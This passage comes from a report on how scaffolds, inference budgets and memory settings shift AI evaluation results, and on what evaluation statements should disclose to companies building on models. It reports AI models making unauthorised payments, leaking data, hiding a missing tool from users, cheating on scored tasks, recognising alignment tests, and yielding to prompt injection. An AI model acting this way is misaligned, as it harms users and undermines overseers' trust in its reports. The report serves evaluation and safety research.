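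That would also explain a result reported in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026). Larger budgets helped agents on Cybench, a benchmark of offensive security tasks, but brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark in which agents investigate an attack from recorded data. On the offensive tasks, the extra money let agents run more commands and gave them more chances to recover from errors. In the investigations, they often spent it on further searches after missing the crucial evidence. An office agent looking for a lost payment in a customer's mail is doing work more like the investigations than the offensive tasks.

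Longer runs can also make results worse. Li and colleagues forced agents to keep working until they had used a set budget, and performance usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Agents that had solved a task in a short run sometimes got it wrong in a longer one. These results seem to conflict with AISI's, but Li and colleagues used older models and measured the text in an agent's context window, with budgets of around 100,000 tokens in their search tests. AISI used newer models, let them summarise old material and counted millions of tokens over the whole run. AISI also observes that extra budget rarely changed results before November 2025, because models lost track of the task. The age of the tested model therefore matters when a provider reads that more computation does or does not help.

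### How a change of memory moved a score from 62.7% to 99.9%

Changing how a model's context is managed has produced one of the largest recorded differences between two tests of the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and its scores depend on how efficiently a model acts compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version.

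| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
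| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is still about 36 points or more when the settings match. A larger budget cannot explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than at max effort in the Standard one.

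OpenAI had described the cause a few weeks earlier, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8% on the benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with OpenAI's explanation.

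ARC Prize defends both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

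The office agent's performance could be closer to either of Astra's scores, depending on how the company wrote its software. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and recommends that customers do the same. A company that drops old messages to save money, or connects through an older interface that loses the reasoning, has built something closer to the Standard harness. It could pay for the highest reasoning effort and still get a worse agent than a competitor with better memory settings.

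Tools can have a similarly large effect. *Proof of Time* (2026), which presents a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, reports that models got almost no answers right on one family of tasks without tools, but about two-thirds right once they could search a fixed collection of evidence. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks. A score measured without tools can therefore be nearly useless for predicting how a product with tools will perform.

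Giving an agent more tools can make it perform worse. Li and colleagues first gave each model only the tools meant for a task, then offered it one shared library for searching, coding, reasoning and office-style services. All ten models had lower average scores with the shared library. GPT-5's score fell 23%, from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only 7%. A few models did better on search tasks because they found a helpful tool meant for something else. An office agent connected to a browser, mail, files and a dozen business programs has a similarly broad set of tools, so a developer's result with a few well-chosen tools may overstate how well that agent will perform.

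### Ten attempts and one unauthorised action

Repeated attempts can raise the chance of harm as well as the chance of success. Suppose a developer gives a model 200 tasks, with one attempt each, and six attempts (3%) end in an unauthorised action, such as a payment that nobody approved. The office-agent company will run ten copies on each task and wants to know on how many tasks at least one copy will take an unauthorised action.

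If every task carries the same 3% risk and the attempts are independent, the answer is 1 − (0.97)^10, or about 26%. If six particular tasks always go wrong and the other 194 never do, the answer stays at 3%, however many copies the company runs. Between these two cases lie many others that would produce the same 3% on average in a test with one attempt per task:

| How the risk is spread over the 200 tasks | Tasks with an unauthorised action after one attempt | After ten attempts |
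|---|---|---|
| Every task carries a 3% risk | 3% | 26% |
| 60 tasks carry a 10% risk, the rest none | 3% | 20% |
| 20 tasks carry a 30% risk, the rest none | 3% | 10% |
| Six tasks always go wrong, the rest never | 3% | 3% |

In general, if task *i* carries a risk *p*ᵢ on each attempt, the expected share of *N* tasks with at least one unauthorised action in *k* attempts is

(1/*N*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*].

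For a given average risk, this share is largest when all tasks carry the same risk and smallest when each task either always fails or never does. A company that knows only the headline 3% can therefore place its own figure only between 3% and 26%. To narrow the range, it needs the failure rate for each task, which the developer can estimate and report after running every task several times.

All four cases produce 60 unauthorised actions, because ten copies attempting 200 tasks each make 2,000 attempts, and 3% of those lead to an unauthorised action. If each action is a payment, the customer may care more about the 60 payments than about how many tasks they came from. The calculation also assumes that the copies do not influence one another. If they share a folder, one copy may save a false instruction that the other nine then follow.

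When a company runs ten copies of a model and keeps one result, performance improves only if the system can recognise a good attempt, but any one copy can cause harm. Discarding the other nine results does not undo an email that a rejected copy has already sent. Most of the added risk disappears if the copies prepare their actions as drafts and only the chosen copy can send emails or make payments. This safeguard depends on how the company designs the scaffold, which testing the model cannot settle.

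A score that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds overstates how useful the model will be to a customer who has no way to check which attempts succeeded. It may be the right score for estimating danger, since an attacker who tries ten exploits finds out immediately which ones work.

### Does safe behaviour survive a change of scaffold?

Most studies of scaffolds measure what a model can do, but a few from 2026 measure how it behaves. The largest effects in these 2026 studies occur with particular combinations of model and scaffold.

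*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. In another, several agents worked together. Each of these lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance as equivalent to no change. The third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a prompt into pieces, gives them to separate workers and combines their answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

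Safety scores fell under map-reduce because it usually dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions, so the workers answered them as open questions. Gringras found that switching the same items between open and multiple-choice formats could by itself shift the measured score by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Some of the loss under map-reduce may therefore come from the way the test measured safety. The dropped options are still a warning to system providers that a scaffold can remove something important from a request without anyone noticing.

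The pooled averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average of the two is of no use to a company using either model. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, although the study covers only four fairly mild kinds of behaviour and none of the dangerous ones that frontier developers worry about most. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

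A smaller experiment from May 2026, reported in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), found a similar dependence on the model. The paper's argument begins with the formula *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), which means that deployed behaviour depends on the model, the scaffold and the context of use. A test of *M* alone cannot determine *B* unless *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference. The paper's example is two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies.

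The test used 180 transcripts from three models under four scaffolds, an average of 15 for each combination. Each scaffold was a set of instructions. One set up a plain chatbot, one told the model to ask for clarification first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, and one told it to help users verify its answers. Coders who did not know which scaffold had produced a transcript scored the model's help with verification from 0 to 2. The verification instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four scaffolds, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot.

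Vishwarupe and colleagues used a small sample, and their score measures help with checking an answer, not harmful conduct. But their result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a provider can copy a safety measure from one model to another and expect the same benefit. If the office-agent company switched from Claude to GPT-4o and kept its instructions and software the same, it could still lose the whole improvement.

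Scaffolds can also make a model much safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a scaffold that makes an agent reason about safety before it acts and adds refusal to its possible actions. With this scaffold, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing 0% of harmful tasks to refusing over 90%, and both still completed nearly all the harmless ones. The 0% baseline lacked the safety reasoning and refusal mechanism, so some of the gain may come simply from giving the agent a way to refuse. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that some harnesses built for scientific work increased compliance with harmful requests, while others reduced it or left it about the same.

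### Does the base model still set the limit?

Goemans and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model still limits what a system can do, and the studies of larger budgets give it considerable support. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally solve more of the hard tasks when given a large budget. On the simulated 20-hour attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before its budget ran out, probably because it lacked the necessary ability. The verification scaffold that raised one model to the top of the scale did not improve GPT-4o's performance.

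On ARC-AGI-3, too, a better model more than made up for a poorer harness. Astra reached 62.7% without the two helpful settings, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with them. The two models played different sets of games, but the public games Sol played seem to have been easier for it, since it scored 13.3% on them in the official harness, against 7.8% on the benchmark's main measure.

Goemans and colleagues reply that even if only the newest models can do the most dangerous things, better scaffolds and larger budgets still matter because they bring a given level of capability within reach of more people. They cite cases in which extra computation at the time of use made up for less training. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, with a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own candidate answers. DeepSeek-V3.2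 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Extra computation can make up for less training only within limits, and these examples do not establish how far a small model could go on a dangerous task.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, examines improvements that people can add to a finished model. It expresses each gain as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Goemans and colleagues report that the paper found specialised data could be equivalent to as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation. These estimates may not describe current systems, because the paper came out before reasoning models made long runs productive.

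A regulator deciding whether to focus on models or products has to weigh both sides of this argument, but a system provider's position is simpler. Once the office-agent company has chosen a model, that model sets the same limit for every product the company could build on it, and the scaffold and budget determine how close each product gets. The developer's tests may have fallen far short of that limit.

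### Why budgets are easier to extrapolate than scaffolds

A provider that plans to exceed the developer's budget can sometimes estimate what will happen. A budget is a single quantity that a tester can raise in steps, and in AISI's cyber tests the success rate followed a regular pattern. If each doubling adds about the same number of points, the success rate at a budget of *B* tokens is roughly

*s*(*B*) = *a* + *b* × log₂(*B*),

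where *b* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a factor of 25, or about 4.6 doublings, so the gain is about 5.4 points per doubling. The same line would predict about 35% with 100 million tokens. No success rate can exceed 100%, so any such line must eventually bend.

McFadyen and colleagues check whether a model's score is still rising at the largest budget. They subtract the score at half that budget from the score at the full budget and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in budget. A model that scores 40% at half the limit and 43% at the limit, for example, is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the 10-million-token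 limit, while none gained much on HealthBench. Publishing scores at two or three budgets is therefore much more useful to a developer's customers than publishing only the score at the largest.

Extrapolation can mislead because an older model's curve may be too flat for its successor, and a curve can also flatten because of a time limit or poor memory management in the test. AISI is trying to develop ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, but still lists the question as open.

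Scaffold additions such as a browser or a calculator cannot be ordered on a scale as inference budgets can, so knowing the effect of ten scaffolds does not tell a tester what the eleventh will do. Goemans and colleagues therefore consider forecasting more promising for inference gains than for systems gains. Researchers can still measure the effect of particular additions, but Neumann and Singh argue that the parts of an AI system can strengthen, weaken or cancel one another, so the office-agent company cannot test its browser and its memory separately and add the results.

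Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a reasonable extrapolation can be wrong. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and finally 62.7%, with each gain smaller than the last. Someone with only those five scores might have guessed that the model would level off below 70%. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

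## What should a scoped evaluation statement contain?

A developer that had run the 200-task test in the previous section could truthfully report that "the model took unauthorised actions in 3% of tests". The office-agent company could not tell from this sentence whether the model had a browser, how long it could run or what the developer counted as unauthorised. The table below gives a fuller statement about the same test. The test, the model and every entry are imaginary.

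| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question and decision | How often does the model exceed its written permissions in clerical work? The developer wanted to decide whether its own file assistant should ask before deleting anything |
| Model version | Example-1, build of 4 May 2026, through the developer's own service |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals on; message filters off; no human approval of actions |
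| Scaffold and tools | The developer's own loop, with a shell (a command line) and file tools; no web access, email or memory between tasks |
| Limits | 200,000 tokens and one attempt per task; no time limit |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers spent three days on instructions that helped the model finish its work; nobody tried to provoke unauthorised actions |
| Tasks and scoring | 200 new clerical tasks; any deletion, change or payment outside a task's written permissions counts as unauthorised; two people read every log |
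| Results and uncertainty | 6 of 200 attempts (3%; 95% interval about 1.4% to 6.4%): four file deletions and two payments in a mock accounting program; task-by-task results in an attached file |
| Trend at the largest budget | Unknown, because the developer used only one budget; 31 of the other 194 attempts ran out of tokens |
| Configurations not tested | Web access, email, repeated attempts, parallel copies, longer runs, instructions hidden in files |
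| Conclusions not supported | A failure rate for any product with those features; a claim that the model can safely make payments unsupervised |
| Retest when | The model version, tools or safeguards change, or a task may use more than 200,000 tokens |

The developer's staff already know nearly everything in the table because they made the choices it records. Leaving out any field lets a reader make a particular mistake.

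### The question, the model and its safeguards

A reader who does not know why a developer ran a test may use the result for the wrong decision. The developer in the specimen ran its test to make a decision about file deletions. The office-agent company has to decide whether an agent may pay invoices on its own, and a test with two improper payments in a mock program is weak evidence for that decision.

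The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to settle the purpose of a test first and to define exactly what they are measuring. The definition then limits what they can claim. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a note by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), adds the context of use to these. A test may represent a typical user, a specialist or a criminal, and it may allow one try or hundreds of rephrasings of the same request.

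Developers can also record in advance what each possible result would mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities drawn up after consulting 23 experts, asks for this. In its sample wording for a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, a score below 60%, the level of a novice with a science degree, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more would be only some evidence for it and would call for further tests. Without thresholds set in advance, a developer could see a score of 65% and then decide that the danger starts at 70%.

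Different questions also call for different evidence. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim:

- To claim that a model has a capability, the tester should use the strongest realistic scaffold, tools and budget, and explain why they are a fair stand-in for a capable user.
- To claim that one model beats another, the tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, choose the scaffolds in advance and report known limitations.
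- To claim that safeguards hold, the tester should attack them as strongly as the relevant adversary could, and report which safeguards were on and how much effort went into the attack.

The 3% result is a claim about how often a model misbehaves, so it fits none of these. OpenAI says in a footnote that the playbook does not settle how to test such claims, and that scaffolds built for longer work may change the kinds of unintended behaviour testers have to watch for. A provider therefore has less agreed practice to rely on when reading a misbehaviour rate than when reading a capability score.

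If the statement omits the exact model version, a reader may attribute an earlier build's results to the released model. How the model was accessed also matters. The shared format for test results in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records who served the model and with what software, because the same weights can produce different results through different services.

Without information about safeguards, readers can overestimate or underestimate a model's risk. A customer protected by the developer's filters might see fewer incidents than a test without filters would suggest. McCaslin and colleagues criticise the practice of reporting only results with the safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be after somebody finds a way around them. Refusals can also lower a capability score, so OpenAI asks testers to report how many attempts refusals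 affected. A provider that sees a low score without that count may conclude that the model can't do something it only refused to do.

### How the tester ran the model

Readers who know nothing about the scaffold tend to treat a score as a property of the model alone. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The difference came from the test software. Somebody comparing LLaMA with a rival could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which score they found.

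If the statement omits the limits on tokens, time and attempts, the company may mistake a rate per attempt for a rate per job. As the previous section showed, a 3% rate per attempt could mean anything from 3% to 26% of jobs when ten copies try each one. OpenAI wants evaluators to report turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost, and to consider giving the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. An attack that works in 2% of attempts at $10 each therefore costs about $500 per success, which makes it a more serious threat than the 2% rate suggests.

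A low score may also result from too little effort by the tester. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure when the tester is making a claim about capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine their prompts or settings to log each change, the reason for it and its effect. It also warns against tuning the setup so closely to the test that the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. For a misbehaviour rate, the reader needs to know whether anyone tried to provoke the behaviour. Nobody did in the specimen, so the 3% does not apply to an agent that reads mail from strangers, some of whom may write instructions meant for the agent.

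If a score was still rising at the largest budget and the developer doesn't say so, readers may mistake the last score for a ceiling. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as performance under that harness and budget, and calling it a lower bound if the tester has pushed as far as is feasible. A developer that has tested only one budget can at least count the attempts that ran out of tokens. In the specimen there were 31, none of them among the six failures. If all 31 had ended in an unauthorised action when given more tokens, there would have been 37 failures in 200 attempts, or 18.5%. That is unlikely, but 18.5% is far above the published interval, which applies only to the token limit tested.

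### What the developer counted

Two versions of a test can share a name but differ in difficulty. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models on the version they recommend, which requires the full set of correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result could conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the scores may have matched only because the format was easier.

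Shortened test names cause a similar problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every score come with a path of up to five levels: the family of tests, any composite index, the individual benchmark, the part of it used and the scoring rule. Its example is a GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH", which is accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of a benchmark called MATH-500. For the office agent, one sample task with its answer, which STREAM also requires, would be more useful than a name because it would help the company see whether the developer's "clerical tasks" resemble its customers' work.

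The scoring rule also has to cover cheating, which affected METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that METR's time-horizon estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about six once successes gained by cheating no longer counted. When a second model does the scoring, ISED asks how far people checked its judgements, because an automatic judge can make systematic classification errors that a larger sample will not remove.

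A developer that publishes a misbehaviour rate should say whether anyone checked for signs that the model recognised the test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that this was a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison condition.

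Without an interval, readers will treat differences that chance could explain as real. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, readers could use task-by-task results to compare them more precisely, because they could set aside the questions on which the models agreed. *New Report*, which introduces statistical methods from NIST, the US standards agency, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty.

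The interval in the specimen, 1.4% to 6.4%, shows how far from 3% the rate might plausibly be on many similar tasks under the same conditions. It does not account for a browser, a longer run or a different scaffold, so the office-agent company would be wrong to treat 6.4% as its worst case.

### Where the result stops applying

When a card does not mention web access, the reader can't tell whether the developer tested the model with it and found nothing or never tested it. A list of untested configurations removes that doubt, though it can't be complete because customers can combine tools in countless ways. The most useful entries are options the developer sells or recommends, such as a web-search tool or parallel agents, since it knows customers will use them. Batzner and colleagues' format similarly requires unknown settings to be marked as missing, with no default assumed.

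A scoped evaluation statement should list the specific conclusions that the results don't support. A general disclaimer such as "Results may not generalise" is true of every test, so nobody can act on it. The specimen instead rules out a claim that a salesperson might well make, that the model can safely make payments unsupervised. McCaslin and colleagues similarly tried to prevent empty answers by replacing vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with concrete ones, such as whether it gives the question-writers' experience in the field. They also want developers to state what evidence would make them abandon their conclusion.

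Results can go out of date without anyone noticing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to state whether they will repeat a test and what would make its findings obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning, changes to the system's components or a new context of use. A numerical trigger is easier to apply than "a significant change". The specimen sets a limit of 200,000 tokens, so engineers at the office-agent company would quickly agree that a six-hour run could exceed it and that their product may need a new test before its first sale.

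### Whom do the existing templates serve?

The twelve fields draw on several templates, which their authors wrote for different readers:

| Template | Main readers | Most useful parts | Gaps for a system provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Developers who write reports and outsiders who review them | Thresholds, scoring, elicitation, human baselines | Covers only chemical and biological benchmarks; no triggers for a new test |
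| Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Auditors, regulators and others who rely on audits | Who ran the test, with what access, time and funding; when the result expires | Leaves the details of each test method to other guides |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, with the Every Eval Ever format, by Batzner and colleagues | Researchers and policy staff | Settings, task-by-task records, comparison of scores from many sources | Decisions made before the test are mostly kept elsewhere |
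| Canadian note, from ISED | Evaluators of all kinds | Intended use, caveats, conflicts of interest, what to withhold | Gives principles without a form to fill in; no triggers for a new test |
| Playbook, from OpenAI | Outside evaluators | Scaffold, budget, checks for cheating and refusals | Leaves misbehaviour rates open; no triggers for a new test |

None of these documents is primarily for system providers, although parts of the Canadian note come close. It calls for enough detail about settings that readers can either repeat a test or relate it to their own use. The others mostly help readers judge whether the tester did good work. System providers need to know that too, but their more pressing problem is working out how well the test matches their own product.

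The templates are weakest on the kind of result in the specimen. The International Network's guide excludes tests of agents and of how models tend to behave, and does not cover how to interpret results. STREAM covers knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Audit Cards do require the evaluator to say whether a test concerned capability or behaviour, and the Every Eval Ever format can store an agent's tool calls and the settings of its test environment. But a small company worried about improper payments will find little agreed guidance on what a good report of this kind of test looks like.

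Grades on these templates measure disclosure, so a high grade doesn't mean that the model is safe, or even that the test was good. STREAM gives a report a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet the standard while describing a badly flawed test. Staufer and colleagues, who graded 20 reports, would have given full marks for review to an evaluator who stated that no one had reviewed the work and justified the omission. A knowledgeable reader can use what is disclosed to find the flaws, but the office-agent company may have no such reader.

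Official guidance in the United States is still in draft. NIST announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including companies that deploy them, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. That makes it more relevant to system providers than most of the templates above, although it is voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks. The International Network's guide, published in July, still builds on the draft.

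Another draft, announced in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out four stages for designing a test around an organisation's own goals. It could help the office-agent company plan its own tests, but it does not give developers a format for reporting their results.

It is uncertain how soon NIST will finish this work. In early November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the NIST centre behind AI 800-2 as lacking a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Later that month, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on studies of how much AI helps people do things. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.) The centre is therefore producing guidance again, but on a different kind of test.

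### A statement that a small company can use

A complete report can be too long for the companies that need it. In the three developers' reports that Reed and colleagues graded, around 20 of STREAM's criteria applied to a typical test. At that rate, a card with 30 tests would need about 600 answers. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria, which keeps the work manageable for the developer. But a company with four engineers is unlikely to read 600 answers.

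Long forms also discourage the people who have to fill them in. Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier checklists duplicated work and never caught on widely, so they accept partly completed records and collect most of the information automatically from existing sources. This leaves many fields empty, and the median benchmark in their collection had 10.7% of its documentation. McCaslin and colleagues instead give no credit for information missing from the developer's report, even if the benchmark's makers have published it elsewhere. Their rule suits a small company better, because its staff don't have time to search several papers for one missing condition.

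A layered document can serve both kinds of reader. It could open with a summary as short as this invented one: "In 200 clerical tasks with shell and file tools but no web access, the model took an unauthorised action in 6 (3%; 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%). Each task got one attempt of up to 200,000 tokens. We did not test web access, repeated attempts or longer runs." The office-agent company can see from this that its product falls outside the test in three ways. The twelve-field table would come next, and the task-by-task results would go in a separate file.

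ISED recommends a different kind of layering, by audience. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material, and "developers or system owners" may receive detailed findings that include vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether a company that builds on another developer's model belongs to the last group or gets only the public version. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The company building on the model then knows that a competent body has reviewed the details, but it still can't compare the undisclosed conditions with its own.

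Machine-readable records would save a small company much of the reading. Every Eval Ever stores each test run as a structured file, with fields for the source, the model, the settings and the meaning of each score, including whether a higher number is better. A developer that uses one of three common testing programs can convert its logs automatically. The office-agent company could describe its own product in the same format, then use a short script to list every test whose budget, number of attempts or web access differed from the product's. Reuel and colleagues already display their records in separate modes for research and policy readers, and a mode for system providers could open with this comparison. A person would still have to read the sample task to judge whether 200 invented clerical tasks resemble a customer's mailbox, because a script can't be used for that.

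Not every result needs all twelve fields in full. ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. A claim that a model cannot help build a weapon should follow STREAM in full, because outside experts need to check the reasoning. For an ordinary score on office work, the developer could begin with the safeguards, tools, limits and untested configurations. Only the developer can supply these facts, and a customer without evaluation expertise can check them against its own product.

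## What do developers' cards tell system providers now?

The newest cards include many details the office-agent company can use, such as whether safeguards were on during a test or how many attempts the model got. But developers tend to report these conditions alongside individual tests, deep inside long documents, so a company that wants to compare the tests with its own product has to collect the conditions itself.

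### OpenAI's tests of agents at work

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the results closest to the office agent come from tests in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated to give the models chances to go wrong, though every task had a safe solution. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user for approval, for example before a purchase.

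| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

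With the policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell by about four-fifths. Astra improved much less, and its rate of data leaks did not fall at all. OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users, but a company that writes its own instructions should check whether its product has anything similar. If it builds on Sol without such a policy, the 38.0% column is the closer match for its product. The tasks were deliberately hard, so neither column predicts how often a customer's agent will pay the wrong person. The transaction rate is higher than the rate for all misaligned outcomes, so OpenAI must have calculated it on a smaller group of tasks.

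OpenAI tests its models for deception under conditions closer to a system provider's product than to its own. OpenAI's own products all include a standard developer prompt with instructions meant to prevent deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI left that prompt out of these tests. In one test, the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and OpenAI counted how often the model failed to admit this in its final message. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. The office-agent company writes its own prompt, so its product will presumably lack the same protection unless the company adds similar instructions.

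The safeguards in use differ from test to test, so a reader can't assume that those described in one chapter apply to the next. OpenAI tested refusals and resistance to jailbreaks without the safeguards it uses in production, but tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place.

Two of the card's results on prompt injection seem to conflict. In a prompt injection, outside text such as a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's automated tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attackers, estimated that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases. Some of the difference comes from the number of attempts. If 0.21% of attacks succeed on average, the share of cases with a success within 15 attempts can be no higher than

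1 − (0.9979)^15 ≈ 3.1%.

The rest must come from other differences between the tests. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions, and these were probably harder to resist. It also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, so the office-agent company should not expect safeguards to remove the risk. The card gives Gray Swan's estimates for one, ten and 15 attempts, and the estimate for ten is the natural starting point for a product whose ten copies may all read the same malicious page.

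OpenAI also names a configuration that its tests missed. It measured whether agents communicate with other agents without being asked. On a simulated message board full of improper instructions, Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. None of these tests covered agents that belong to the same user and run in the same harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, although OpenAI had noticed such agents communicating in internal testing. The office agent's ten copies also belong to one user and may share a scaffold, so the company has a specific reason to test them together.

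OpenAI attaches explicit limits to some of Astra's best results, and these are specific enough for a system provider to act on. Astra had a clean record in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted targets, so it is limited evidence about other tasks and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. In another test, OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to simulate how Astra would behave when its employees used it, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI considers this mainly a signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

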